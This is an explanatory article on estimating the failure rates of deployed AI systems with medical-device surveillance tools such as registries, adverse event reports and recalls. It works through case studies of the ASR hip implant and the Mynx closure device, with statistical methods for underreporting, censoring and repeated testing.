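# Estimating the failure rates of deployed AI systems with registries, adverse event reports and recalls

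## What a failure rate requires, and why counting reports does not give one

Postmarket surveillance means monitoring a product's safety and performance once people are using it. Medical device regulators have done this for decades, because the trials that precede approval involve few patients and end early, while an implant may stay in the body for twenty years. Their main instruments are registries, adverse event reports and recalls. AI systems now read scans, drive taxis and answer questions from the public, and the people who regulate or buy them want to know their failure rates, as a surgeon does for a hip implant. A failure rate is the number of failures, under a stated definition, per unit of use, such as a scan, a mile, a conversation or a year. Whether these instruments can supply such a rate for AI depends on what each of them records.

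### Registries, adverse event reports and recalls

A registry enrols every use or recipient of a product, failed or not, and follows the outcome. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators, includes this coverage in its definition of a device registry, which "comprehensively covers the population defined by exposure to particular device(s)" (*Principles of International System of Registries Linked to Other Data Sources*, 2016). For example, the joint replacement registry for England, Wales and Northern Ireland links each replacement operation to any later operation that revises it. Because the registry also includes implants that did not fail, an analyst can divide the number of failures by the total number of implants.

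An adverse event report records one suspected harm or malfunction. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes such reports on devices in a database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains that manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions, and doctors and patients may report whatever they choose. In March 2026 the FDA announced that a single system for all its products, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, would replace MAUDE in May.

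A recall is a firm's or regulator's action to correct or withdraw a product already in use. According to FDA's *What is a Medical Device Recall?*, the company nearly always starts the recall, and the agency then assigns it a class from I to III, where class I means a reasonable chance of serious health problems or death. Some recalls only change a product's labels or settings and leave it in use. Companies often cannot tell which units will fail and may recall an entire lot or model, so the number of recalled units is a poor estimate of the number of failures.

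Surveillance is passive, as with MAUDE, when the regulator waits for users, firms or journalists to report failures. It is active when someone looks for failures in records that cover all use, or a known sample of it. GAO's *FDA Has Begun Building an Active Postmarket Surveillance System* (2024), an audit for the US Congress, describes active surveillance as continuing analysis of health records, billing claims and registries. Congress ordered such a system for devices in 2012, but in mid-2024 the FDA was still planning to start, with two devices, by the end of that year. One obstacle was that health records and claims often lack the code that identifies the patient's device. The same audit cites a journalists' analysis that linked devices to more than 1.7 million injuries and 83,000 deaths in ten years of FDA data. A failure rate cannot be calculated from these totals without the number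 of devices in use.

### One count, three unknowns

The number of reports a product attracts depends on how much people use it, how often it fails and how many of the failures anyone reports:

expected reports = exposure × failure rate × reporting fraction

Exposure, the denominator of the rate, is the amount of use during which a failure could have happened. The reporting fraction is the share of actual failures that reach the database; a fraction below one is underreporting. AI incident databases are public collections of AI harms, compiled mostly from news reports. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that raw counts in these databases mix these same quantities together. A count may rise because a product has become more dangerous, because it is used more, or because news coverage has increased.

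No statistical method can separate exposure, failure rate and reporting probability from the count alone. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (Brennan, Bannick and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard model. Failures follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent events at a steady average rate, with mean λ, which here is exposure times failure rate. Each failure then reaches the database with probability p. The reported count is therefore also Poisson, with mean λp, so it can be used to estimate the product λp but not λ or p separately. A count of 100 fits an expected 100 failures with full reporting exactly as well as an expected 10,000 failures with 1% reporting.

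Adding variables that predict failure and others that predict reporting may not separate the two rates. Brennan and colleagues simulated a simple case with 50 data points and one variable of each kind, and the estimates were too unstable to show even whether the reporting variable raised or lowered reporting. Information from outside the database helps, either as a subset of cases with complete reporting or as an independent estimate of p. Stoner, Economou and Drummond (2018), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data*, had such an estimate for tuberculosis in Brazil, where separate studies put the share of cases detected at 91%, 84% and 87% in three successive years. Their corrected counts depend heavily on that estimate, so an error in it would have made the counts wrong too.

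Two invented products show how far a raw count can mislead.

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 100 | 20 |
| Uses | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Reporting fraction | 10% | 1% |
| Actual failures | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Failures per 1,000 uses | 1 | 40 |

Product A has five times as many reports as Product B, but B fails forty times as often. Dividing reports by uses corrects part of the error. It gives 0.1 reports per 1,000 uses for A and 0.4 for B, which is the right order, though the gap shrinks from fortyfold to fourfold. The order is right only by chance, because it depends on the reporting fractions. If these were swapped, the same reports and uses would mean 10 failures per 1,000 uses for A and 4 for B.

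FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* likewise warns readers not to use its reports to estimate event rates, follow a rate over time or compare devices. Its reasons include underreporting and the lack of information about how often people use each device. It also notes that a report may not describe a device failure at all, which the identity does not account for. The FDA repeats the warning about rates for the new system and adds that it holds many duplicates. A count of reports can therefore be too high as well as too low, and a diligent manufacturer can look worse than a careless one. Reports are still useful as a signal, meaning evidence that a product may have a problem, and as a source on causes. For example, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) uses incident narratives to classify causes but gives no rates.

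### Rare failures and the meaning of zero

Even if every failure reaches the record, chance still matters when failures are few. The lower end of the usual 95% interval for a Poisson count is the mean at which a count at least as high as the one observed would have a 2.5% chance. The upper end is the mean at which a count at least as low would have a 2.5% chance. The interval is 81 to 122 for 100 observed failures, 12 to 31 for 20, and 1.1 to 10.2 for 4. Dividing both ends by exposure gives the interval for the rate.

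If Product B's reporting fraction is known to be 1%, the Poisson interval for its failure rate is 24 to 62 per 1,000 uses. If the 1% is a guess and the true fraction could be anywhere from 0.5% to 5%, the central estimate alone could be anywhere from 80 down to 8 per 1,000. Collecting more reports narrows the Poisson interval but does not reduce the uncertainty about the reporting fraction, which is usually the larger of the two in passive data.

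The interval also assumes that failures are independent. But one faulty software release can cause hundreds of failures at once, and counts then vary more than the Poisson model predicts. This is called overdispersion. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends a quasi-Poisson correction, which estimates the extra variation from the data and widens the interval to match.

If the chance of failure in each use is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent uses is (1 − r)^n. When a record shows no failures, setting this expression equal to 5% and solving for r gives the highest failure rate that the record does not rule out with 95% confidence. For n above about 30, that rate is close to 3/n. (The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20. An interval that leaves 2.5% at each end gives 3.7/n instead.) Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied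 this rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder, none of which reported a major vascular injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bounds ranged from 0.4% to 12% of procedures, depending on the size of the series.

A system must therefore be used a great deal before anyone can claim that it very rarely fails. Three thousand uses without a failure support a claim of fewer than one failure per 1,000 uses, and a claim of fewer than one per 100 million miles takes 300 million miles without a failure. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) estimates that demonstrating differences in severe driving outcomes takes hundreds of millions of miles.

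All of this holds only if someone would have noticed a failure. If observers catch and report a share d of failures, the bound becomes 3/(n × d). When d is 1%, three thousand uses without a report rule out only failure rates above one in ten. If d is unknown and might be zero, the absence of reports sets no bound. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers to ask, before they interpret a count of zero, how thoroughly anyone looked for harm. *Missing data as data* uses the example of burglaries, where no reports from 99% of a population is better evidence than no reports from 10%.

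Drug regulators advise firms against using the reporting rate to estimate the frequency of side effects that first appear in reports after a drug goes on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that, under the regulators' guidance, firms should instead assign a frequency from 3/n, where n is the number of patients in the trials. This rule can overstate the frequency, sometimes badly, but it is based on patients whom investigators were watching.

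### What is harder with AI

A hip implant that loosens causes pain, and the patient goes back to a surgeon, but many AI errors produce no such sign. If a program misses a small bleed on a brain scan, its output looks like any other negative result, and if the radiologist misses the bleed too, the case is closed. An error like this, which nobody reports because nobody recognises it, is called a silent failure. Stricter reporting duties cannot uncover silent failures, because the people who must report don't know that anything went wrong. Finding them requires checking outputs against the true answer or, more often, against a surrogate label, a stand-in such as the radiologist's report, which has errors of its own.

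Checks can also come late or measure the wrong thing. *Validation is not enough* followed clinical prediction systems after deployment and found cases in which a risk score still ranked sicker patients above healthier ones, but its probabilities had become wrong. A hospital that monitored only the ranking would have missed the problem. For the sepsis score in that study, the diagnosis needed to check a prediction typically arrived 3 to 14 days later. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* argues that incident reporting is poorly suited to detecting slow decline, because there may be no single event to prompt a report.

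A failure rate also requires a definition of failure. A fractured implant has clearly failed, but failure is harder to define for AI. Babic and colleagues give examples that the FDA's category of "malfunction" does not capture well, such as a model that performs poorly in a population unlike its training data, or one that gives very different answers for similar patients. In both cases, the software may be running exactly as its maker built it. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* lists the lack of an agreed failure definition among the field's open problems. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) borrows a remedy from epidemiology, where standard case definitions let two hospitals count the same disease in the same way. Agreement does not seem close. In three workshops and a literature review, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, found repeated calls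 for guidance on incident monitoring and field studies.

Performance also depends on the setting. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a COVID-19 diagnostic model whose accuracy moved between 0.66 and 0.74 over 19 weeks of use, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A rate from one hospital in one season may not hold elsewhere or later, and many hospitals do not check whether it does. In a national US sample, 58.1% of hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024. Software updates also change the product. According to *From model failure to system harm*, 44.9% of the FDA-authorised radiology AI devices in one analysis had received updates, so failures and uses recorded under one name may come from several versions.

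Finally, a person usually stands between the output and the harm. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* collects reviews in which clinicians relied too much on a suggestion, missed something because the software had not flagged it, or grew tired of alerts. IMDRF notes that device outcomes in general also vary with the clinician's skill and the choice of patients, so shared responsibility is not new. But with AI there are two rates to estimate, one for wrong outputs and one for wrong decisions. If a radiologist catches a false alarm, the output was still wrong, but the harm was prevented. The two counts can differ widely for the same product in the same month, and a critic and a vendor can each quote the one that suits them. For harm to patients, *From model failure to system harm* found no single estimate with a denominator in the healthcare literature.

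### Four questions for any record of failures

We test each case that follows with four questions: what counts as a failure, who detects it, what the denominator is, and what remains unseen.

A failure rate first requires a definition of failure, because a crash rate and an injury rate are different figures even for the same cars. It also matters who detects failures, because a record that depends on user complaints differs from one in which somebody checks every case. The denominator needs as much care as the count. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* treats exposure as part of what an evaluation measures, since choosing between miles and trips, or between all users and the heaviest ones, changes what the rate measures.

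If the reports are genuine and the number of uses is known, but nobody has measured how many failures went unreported, the reports give only a lower bound on the failure rate. Product B's 20 reports from 50,000 uses would suggest a rate of at least 0.4 failures per 1,000, sampling error aside, but the true rate could still be 0.4 per 1,000 or 40 per 1,000.

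## Hip implants: how national registries found a failing device

Joint replacement registries, unlike adverse event databases, do not depend on anyone deciding to report a failure. The best-known failing device they identified was the ASR (Articular Surface Replacement), a hip implant from DePuy Orthopaedics, a division of Johnson & Johnson. Both of its bearing surfaces were made of a cobalt–chromium alloy, so metal rubbed on metal. DePuy sold a resurfacing version, which caps the worn head of the thigh bone, and the ASR XL, a conventional total replacement with a stem inside the bone. About 93,000 people received either version between July 2003 and the worldwide recall in August 2010, according to *Living with a recalled implant*, a study of patients' experiences.

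Only about 6% of these implants were in Australia, where Graves (2011), in *What is happening with hip replacement?*, counts 4,410 conventional ASRs and 1,167 resurfacings. Yet the Australian registry, which Graves directed, found the problem first. *Framing the failure of medical implants*, a study of press coverage, dates the Australian registry's report of high revision rates to 2007 and the England and Wales registry's first such report to 2009. Joint registries count revisions as failures. A revision is a further operation to remove or replace part of the implant.

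### How a registry calculates a revision rate

The Australian Orthopaedic Association (AOA) National Joint Replacement Registry's *Annual Report* (2007) describes how staff at 289 public and private hospitals recorded operations on a paper form in the operating theatre and sent the forms in each month. The registry then compared the forms with health department records, which allowed it to measure underreporting directly. For 2005–06 the comparison confirmed more than 96% of the registry's entries and found almost 400 operations that hospitals had not submitted, so the registry could ask for the missing details. New South Wales and Queensland supplied only totals, so the registry could not match individual records there.

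The form also lists the exact components. Surgeons combine different cups, heads and stems, and one combination may fail more often than another. When a patient later has a revision, the hospital submits another form, and the registry links the two.

Each implant then contributes the time from insertion to revision, the patient's death or the date of analysis, whichever comes first. The sum of these times is the number of component-years. *BHR (Birmingham Hip Resurfacing)*, a page on the patients' website Surface Hippy, reproduces Australian registry figures for 1999 to 2007 in which the time in place makes a large difference.

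| | ASR resurfacing | Birmingham resurfacing |
|---|---|---|
| Implants | 753 | 6,773 |
| Revisions | 31 | 166 |
| Share revised | 4.1% | 2.5% |
| Component-years | 1,042 | 19,585 |
| Revisions per 100 component-years | 3.0 | 0.8 |

Per component-year, the ASR's revision rate was three and a half times that of the Birmingham device, an older competitor. The share of ASRs revised was only about 1.7 times as high, because the average ASR had been in place for 1.4 years, against 2.9 years for the Birmingham. At the Birmingham rate, surgeons would have revised about 9 ASRs instead of 31. The 95% Poisson interval for a count of 31 is 21 to 44, which excludes 9.

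The registry screens every component in much the same way. Its software flags a component if its revision rate per 100 component-years is more than twice its group's rate and if there would be less than a 5% chance of that many revisions at the group's rate. Because the registry tests many components, some will meet both criteria by chance, so senior surgeons and statisticians review each flagged component before the registry names it. As of 2007, the registry had named only a few. Most of the other flagged components had been used in too few operations, or the reviewers could not rule out other causes. *Data Resource Profile*, a recent description of the registry, also describes a third stage, in which an independent panel of surgeons decides.

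### Kaplan–Meier estimates and the effect of death

A rate per component-year gives the first year after surgery the same weight as the sixth. In its registry report, the NZOA, New Zealand's orthopaedic association, calls this rate the more accurate measure when follow-up times vary widely. But it can make a new implant look safer than it is if the failures come late. The ASR XL's relative risk seems to have changed with time, since Graves gives a hazard ratio of 4.9 that applies only after the first 18 months.

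Registries therefore also publish the cumulative percentage revised, an estimate of the share of implants that surgeons will have revised by a given time after the operation. This is hard to estimate because many implants have not been in place that long. If a patient had the operation two years before the analysis, nobody knows whether the implant will have been revised by year five. Statisticians call such a record censored. Leaving it out discards two years of information, and counting it as a success makes the implant look better than it is.

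The Kaplan–Meier method uses each record for as long as it lasts. At every time when a revision occurs, the analyst divides the number of revisions, d, by the number of implants still under observation, n:

share unrevised at time t = product of (1 − d/n) over all revision times up to t

The cumulative percentage revised is 100 times one minus this share. Suppose a registry follows ten implants.

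| Years since operation | Under observation | Event | Share unrevised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 revision | 9/10 = 90% |
| 2 | 9 | 3 records end | 90% |
| 3 | 6 | 1 revision | 90% × 5/6 = 75% |
| 5 | 5 | Analysis | 75% |

The cumulative percentage revised at five years is 25%. The implants accumulated 1 + 6 + 3 + 25 = 35 component-years, so the rate is 5.7 revisions per 100 component-years. Surgeons revised two of the ten implants, or 20%. The Kaplan–Meier figure of 25% is higher because the method assumes that the three implants whose records ended at year two would have failed at the same rate as the rest after that.

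That is reasonable if the three patients had their operations more recently. If they died, it is wrong, because nobody will revise their implants, and the share revised within five years is 20%. Death is then a competing event. An alternative, the cumulative incidence function, accounts for it by multiplying d/n at each revision time by the share of patients who were neither revised nor dead just before, and adding the results. In the example this gives (1 × 1/10) + (6/10 × 1/6) = 20%.

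The size of the error depends on how many patients die. Gillam, Ryan and colleagues (2010), in *Competing risks survival analysis applied to data from the Australian Orthopaedic Association*, compared the two methods on the Australian registry's records. Among 5,802 patients aged 75 to 84 who had received a one-piece implant for a hip fracture, more than half died during the study. The estimated five-year revision risk for this group was 6.3% with Kaplan–Meier and 4.3% with the cumulative incidence function. In patients under 70 with osteoarthritis, the Kaplan–Meier estimate was only 1.4% higher in relative terms. The choice of method also affected a comparison of two implant types, where the difference was statistically significant under Kaplan–Meier but not under the alternative. A low cumulative incidence may only mean that patients died before their implants failed, so it does not prove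 that an implant lasts.

For the ASR the error was probably small. The average age was 55 in one hospital's series of 79 ASR hips.

### From the first flag to the recall

A timeline from the Parliament of Australia shows how Johnson & Johnson and surgeons responded to the registry's findings. The registry's October 2006 annual report mentioned the ASR resurfacing, but the difference in revision rates was not yet statistically significant. In September 2007 Johnson & Johnson discussed the rates with the Australian regulator. The company agreed to restrict the resurfacing to surgeons who took further training and to warn those already using it. A month later the registry formally identified the resurfacing as having a higher than expected revision rate. By May 2008, 15 surgeons had stopped using it, 16 said they would continue, and overall use had fallen sharply.

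The registry took longer to detect the problem with the ASR XL. In October 2008 it found a high revision rate only when surgeons paired the device with the Corail stem. A year later the rate was high with any stem, and DePuy withdrew both versions of the ASR from Australia in December 2009.

The worldwide recall followed in August 2010. The British device regulator reported that DePuy had found a higher five-year revision rate than expected across the entire size range (MHRA, 2010). DePuy Orthopaedics (2010) cited new, unpublished data from the England and Wales registry, which showed five-year revision rates of about 12% for the resurfacing device and 13% for the ASR XL.

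The peer-reviewed Australian figures come from de Steiger, Hang and colleagues (2011), who analysed all the ASR operations in the registry to the end of 2009. At five years, the cumulative revision rate was 10.9% for the resurfacing (95% interval 8.7% to 13.6%), against 4.0% for other resurfacings. It was 9.3% for the ASR XL (7.3% to 11.9%), against 3.4% for other conventional hips. Both rates were about 2.7 times those of the alternatives. Both registries showed that the ASR XL had a high revision rate, but the English and Welsh estimate was higher, above the top of the Australian interval.

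Detection took about four years from the first Australian operations, and the worldwide recall took nearly three more. Some of the first delay was unavoidable, because implants take time to fail. The second delay was more institutional. In September 2008 the Australian regulator began reviewing whether its procedure for investigating such implants was fair, and it did not process the implants newly identified in the 2008 report until 2009. Operations continued in the meantime, and the final Australian count of ASR resurfacings is 414 higher than the count in the table above. Annual reporting also adds months of delay, which a registry with automatic alerts can avoid. Even so, Graves credits the registry with reducing the ASR's use in Australia and making Australia the first country to withdraw the device.

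### Pooling registries across countries

A single country may use too few copies of an implant to detect a problem, so registries combine their results. If they define a revision in the same way and identify the same device, they can do this without sharing patient records, because each needs to supply only its number of revisions and component-years. *Outcome and reproducibility of data concerning the Oxford unicompartmental knee arthroplasty* took these totals for an implant that replaces one side of the knee from published annual reports.

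| Registry | Revisions | Component-years | Revisions per 100 component-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 595 | 30,720 | 1.9 |
| Finland | 147 | 6,417 | 2.3 |
| Sweden | 83 | 4,900 | 1.7 |
| Total | 825 | 42,037 | 2.0 |

The 95% interval for the total is 1.8 to 2.1, but simple addition assumes the true rate is the same in all three countries. A random-effects meta-analysis lets the true rates differ. It estimates the variance between countries, τ², and gives each country a weight of 1/(v + τ²), where v is the sampling variance of that country's estimate. For the logarithm of the rate, v is roughly one divided by the number of revisions.

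For these three countries, the standard DerSimonian–Laird formula gives a τ² of about 0.009. The pooled rate is still 2.0, but the interval widens to between 1.7 and 2.3. Australia's weight falls from 72% to 45%, because a large registry gives a precise rate for its own country but provides less information about rates elsewhere. Three countries are too few to estimate τ² well, so even the wider interval may be too narrow.

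Totals like these cannot be adjusted later for patients' ages or diagnoses. Federated analysis avoids this problem by having each registry run the same program on its own records and share only the output. In *Medical Devices and Real-World Data*, Alcalde-Herraiz and Prieto-Alhambra (2026) favour this approach, together with links to electronic health records.

In practice, registries share few definitions. *Quality and Utility of European Cardiovascular and Orthopaedic Registries* (Hoogervorst, Geurkink and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 20 heart and 26 joint registries against 33 items, such as completeness and how the registry defines an outlier. The median heart registry published 33% of the items and the median joint registry 60%. No heart registry reported what share of procedures it captured. Sixteen joint registries reported shares ranging from 19% for hips in Ireland to 98–99% for knees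 in Denmark. Together, the registries reported revision rates at 30 different follow-up times.

Five of the joint registries and none of the heart registries named implants with outlying results. No two registries defined an outlier in the same way, and only one implant appeared on more than one registry's list. The disagreement is smaller than it seems. *Safety notices and registry outlier data measure different aspects of safety* quotes the Australian, British and Swiss definitions for knee implants, which all start from a revision rate more than twice that of the group and differ mainly in the statistical test. The lists also overlap little partly because countries use different implants. The reviewers relied on public documents, so some registries may hold better data than they publish.

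In *From Registry to Reality*, a commentary on the review, Holtzman and Redberg (2025) agree that registries need standard outcomes. They add that US records still do not consistently include device codes. The FDA's active surveillance system began monitoring its first two devices in December 2024 but had published no results by November 2025.

Hoogervorst, Nelissen and colleagues (2026) reply to this and other commentaries in *How to Make Medical Device Registry Data Fit for Purpose*. They warn that better coordination will not solve everything. Only 68% of total knee prostheses appear in at least two registries in sufficient numbers, so for the rest there may be nothing to pool. A bad variant can also go unnoticed among better-performing variants sold under the same name, a problem they call camouflage. And if surgeons in one country are slower to revise a poor implant, a pooled rate reflects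 local habits as well as the quality of the device.

### What revision rates miss

The AOA National Joint Replacement Registry's 2007 report calls revision an unambiguous measure of the need for further intervention. A revision shows that an operation took place, but a hip can fail without one. *Silent soft tissue pathology is common with a modern metal-on-metal hip arthroplasty* followed the 79 ASR hips mentioned above with MRI scans and found frequent tissue damage that caused no symptoms. A patient in pain may also be too frail for surgery, or may refuse it. A registry that counts revisions records none of these hips as failures until a surgeon operates. Asking patients about pain and movement would identify some of them, but only five of the 26 European joint registries reported doing so.

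Revision rates can also overstate how often a device fails. Graves pointed out in 2011 that surgeons had no evidence on whether a high level of metal in the blood justified revising a hip. After a recall, some surgeons may well revise hips they would have left alone a year earlier, which would raise the device's revision rate even though the device has not changed.

Comparisons between devices can also mislead, because surgeons do not assign implants at random. In the Australian data, women had more revisions after resurfacing than men, and men's risk was significantly higher after 65. An implant that surgeons often chose for women would look worse for that reason alone. Registries can adjust for age and sex, which they record, but less easily for a surgeon's experience with a particular implant. Johnson & Johnson's first remedy, further training, made sense only if technique explained some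 of the failures. According to the 2026 reply, regulators and manufacturers want to rule out such explanations before they act, which also takes time.

The choice of comparison group also matters. Which Medical Device's *National Joint Registry of England and Wales publishes 8th Annual report* (2011) gave seven-year revision rates of 3% for cemented hips and 13.6% for metal-on-metal hips with a stem. If a registry compared each metal-on-metal hip only with other metal-on-metal hips, very poor implants would stay below a threshold of twice the group's rate. De Steiger and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the ASR XL both with all other conventional hips and with the other metal-on-metal ones, and found that it did worse than either group.

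### Why the method suited hip implants

A patient receives a hip implant once, on a known date, in an operating theatre where staff already record what they use, so enrolling the patient in a registry adds one form. The count of implants is reliable, and because the registry records each patient's identity, it can link the implant to a revision done years later in another hospital.

The product also stays the same. An ASR implanted in 2004 was still the same model in 2010, so the registry could combine six years of results under one name. When surgeons used different stems with it, the registry could separate the combinations because the forms listed the stem.

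Finally, a revision is hard to miss because it takes place in a hospital that reports to the registry. Nobody has to judge whether it happened, even if surgeons disagree about when it is needed. A program that reads scans meets none of these conditions by default, because a hospital may run it thousands of times a week, updates change it, and its failures can go unnoticed.

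## The Mynx closure device: automatic alerts from a pooled heart registry

The Australian hip registry took about four years to identify the ASR, partly because hip implants take years to fail. When failures appear within hours or days, software can check a registry every few months and raise an alert automatically. Resnic, Majithia and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Registry-Based Prospective, Active Surveillance of Medical-Device Safety* on Mynx, a device that seals an artery after a heart procedure. Doctors already suspected Mynx of causing extra complications.

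The procedure is percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI), in which a cardiologist passes a thin tube through an artery to open a blocked vessel in the heart. If the tube goes in through the femoral artery, at the top of the leg, staff must close the puncture afterwards, either by pressing on it by hand or by using a closure device. The device is quicker and more comfortable for the patient, but the puncture may bleed with either method.

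US hospitals send records of these procedures to the CathPCI Registry, which covers about 90% of them. The study compared 73,124 patients who received Mynx between January 2011 and September 2013 with similar patients who received other closure devices.

| Outcome before discharge | Mynx | Other devices | Relative risk (95% interval) | First alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any vascular complication | 1.2% | 0.8% | 1.59 (1.42–1.78) | 9 months |
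| Bleeding at the puncture that needed treatment | 0.4% | 0.3% | 1.34 (1.10–1.62) | 27 months |
| Blood transfusion | 1.8% | 1.5% | 1.23 (1.13–1.34) | 12 months |

The first row shows the main outcome, which combines bleeding or a haematoma (a pool of clotted blood) at the puncture, bleeding deep in the abdomen, and any other vessel damage that needed treatment. The difference is about one extra complication for every 225 Mynx recipients. The relative risk was higher in women, in patients with diabetes and in those aged 70 or over. Resnic and colleagues repeated the analysis on 48,992 patients from 2014 and 2015, and every alert recurred.

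### How DELTA compares like with like

The software is called DELTA, for Data Extraction and Longitudinal Trend Analysis. Majithia, Matheny and colleagues describe how it works in *Impact of early surveillance on safety signal identification in the CathPCI DELTA study*, and extend the analysis back to July 2009. The researchers fixed the outcomes, the comparison devices and the statistical methods in a written protocol before they saw any data, so they could not search through dozens of outcomes for one on which Mynx did badly.

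Doctors do not choose closure devices at random, any more than surgeons do hip implants, so DELTA has to adjust for differences between the patients. It calculates a propensity score for each one, which is the estimated probability, p, that a patient with those characteristics would receive Mynx. The score comes from a logistic regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₁₅x₁₅

The x's are 15 facts from the registry, such as age, sex, diabetes, kidney function, whether the procedure was an emergency and how many vessels the cardiologist treated. The b's are weights that the regression fits to the choices doctors made.

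DELTA pairs each Mynx recipient with a patient who received another device within six months of the recipient's procedure and whose score differs by no more than 0.01. The two patients may differ in age and illnesses, since different combinations can give the same score. But over thousands of pairs, the 15 characteristics should be about equally common in both groups. Majithia and colleagues found that no characteristic differed between the groups by more than a tenth of a standard deviation.

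The six-month limit matters because record-keeping changes. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes an early trial of a similar system in the United States, in which an older whooping cough vaccine seemed to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, though earlier studies had suggested the opposite. The researchers found that recorded seizure rates had changed sharply over time, most likely because data collection had improved.

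Every three months, DELTA adds the new records, matches the patients again and recalculates both complication rates from all the data so far. It raises an alert if the confidence interval for the difference between the rates excludes zero. This interval has to be wider than the usual 95% interval because DELTA repeats the test with each update.

### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

If two devices are equally safe, a single test at the 5% level still has a 5% chance of showing a difference. Each further test is another opportunity for such a false alarm. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the probability of at least one false alarm as 13% after four equally spaced looks, 19% after ten and 25% after twenty. The figure for ten looks is lower than the 40% that ten unrelated tests would give, because each look includes all the earlier data and so the results tend to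 agree.

In the invented example below, devices A and B both have a true complication rate of 1%. The statistic z is the difference between their observed rates divided by the standard error of that difference. In a single test at the 5% level, the difference is significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

| Quarter | Patients per device so far | Complications, A | Complications, B | z | Corrected threshold |
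|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 58 | 45 | 1.3 | 4.05 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 118 | 88 | 2.1 | 2.86 |
| 3 | 15,000 | 165 | 140 | 1.4 | 2.34 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 212 | 194 | 0.9 | 2.02 |

An analyst who used 1.96 every time would have raised an alarm about device A in the second quarter, and most of the difference would have disappeared six months later. The corrected thresholds follow the O'Brien–Fleming method, a version of which DELTA uses. At look k of K planned looks, the threshold is C × √(K/k), with C chosen so that the chance of a false alarm across all the looks is 5%. For four looks, C is 2.02. An early alarm, when there is little data, therefore requires very strong evidence, and the final threshold is close to the ordinary 1.96.

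Correcting the threshold delays the alert when the device really is worse. If the 73,124 Mynx recipients had been spread evenly over the study's 11 quarters, the expected z after the first quarter would have been about 2.6. An uncorrected test, with a threshold of 1.96, would probably have raised an alert then, but the corrected threshold was 6.9. By the third quarter, the expected z would have risen to 4.5 and the corrected threshold would have fallen to 4.0. This rough calculation puts the alert at nine months, when the real one came, so the correction delayed it by about six months.

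Drug and vaccine regulators often use a different sequential test, the maximised sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT). At each look, the analyst calculates how many times more likely the data are if the risk is raised than if it is not, and declares a signal if the result passes a threshold fixed in advance. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* (2026) points out that most such methods assume that the data behind earlier tests will not change. DELTA may not fully meet this condition because it rematches patients each quarter, which can change the comparison group.

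False alarms also depend on how well the compared groups match, so researchers tested DELTA on a case where they expected no alert. They used data on 95,925 patients from the same registry to monitor five catheters that remove clots during a heart attack. After 33 months, DELTA had raised no alert for the main outcome of death or a major cardiac event in hospital.

### What voluntary reports would have shown

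Bleeding at the puncture is a known risk of PCI with any closure device. A cardiologist who sees one case has no particular reason to blame Mynx, and even one who sees several cannot easily tell a 1.2% rate from a 0.8% rate. The problem appears only when someone compares the two rates, so it would be hard to find in a database of individual reports.

In an editorial, Resnic and Majithia (2017) cite a US Inspector General's estimate that only 0.5% of adverse events involving devices reached the FDA. The registry figures imply about 880 vascular complications among the Mynx recipients and 550 in the matched group. At that rate, the FDA would have received about four reports on Mynx and three on the other devices. The reporting fraction for these complications is unknown and could well differ from 0.5%.

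The editorial also describes interviews with 22 doctors who implant heart and orthopaedic devices, all of whom considered reporting unnecessary, impossible or futile. In the registry, by contrast, hospital staff fill in the same form for every patient and do not have to decide whether the device was to blame. The registry therefore supplied a denominator and a comparison group, and its quarterly updates made it possible to date the first alert.

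The FDA can also order a manufacturer to run a study after approval. Resnic and Majithia report that none of 223 such studies ordered between 2005 and 2011 led to a recall or withdrawal. In a separate analysis they cite, the median cost per study was $2.16 million. They would rather spend the money on registries.

A trial large enough to find the Mynx problem would have been difficult to run, because it would have needed about 7,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference with a single test. *Comparison of MynxGrip vascular closure device and manual compression for closure after femoral access angiography* reports a randomised trial of a later version of the device. Major vascular complications occurred only in the MynxGrip group, but there were too few for the difference to be statistically significant.

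### What followed the alert

The data supported an alert by September 2011, but the study did not appear until January 2017. In an accompanying editorial, two cardiologists at Johns Hopkins, Jon Resar and Myron Weisfeldt, urged the FDA to warn physicians, according to *Researchers link higher surgical complication rates to FDA approved vascular closure device* in Becker's Hospital Review. Cardinal Health, which made Mynx at the time, replied that it had data supporting the safety and efficacy of its closure devices. The article gives no response from the FDA, but the agency must have known about the findings, since it had helped to fund the study and employed two of its authors.

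Mynx devices stayed on the market. The manufacturer launched a version with a new delivery system in 2018, and FDA approved another version, for veins, in June 2024 (FDA, *MYNX CONTROL Venous Vascular Closure Device (VCD) 6F-12F*). A recall of MynxGrip in November 2023 concerned a carton label, not complication rates.

Majithia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled how to respond to an alert. In a registry this large, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so they recommend deciding in advance how big a difference would justify action. A higher death rate might warrant a quick response on weaker evidence, while a modest excess of bleeding might warrant better training or a design change. They would tolerate little extra risk from closure devices, because most PCI procedures can be done without one.

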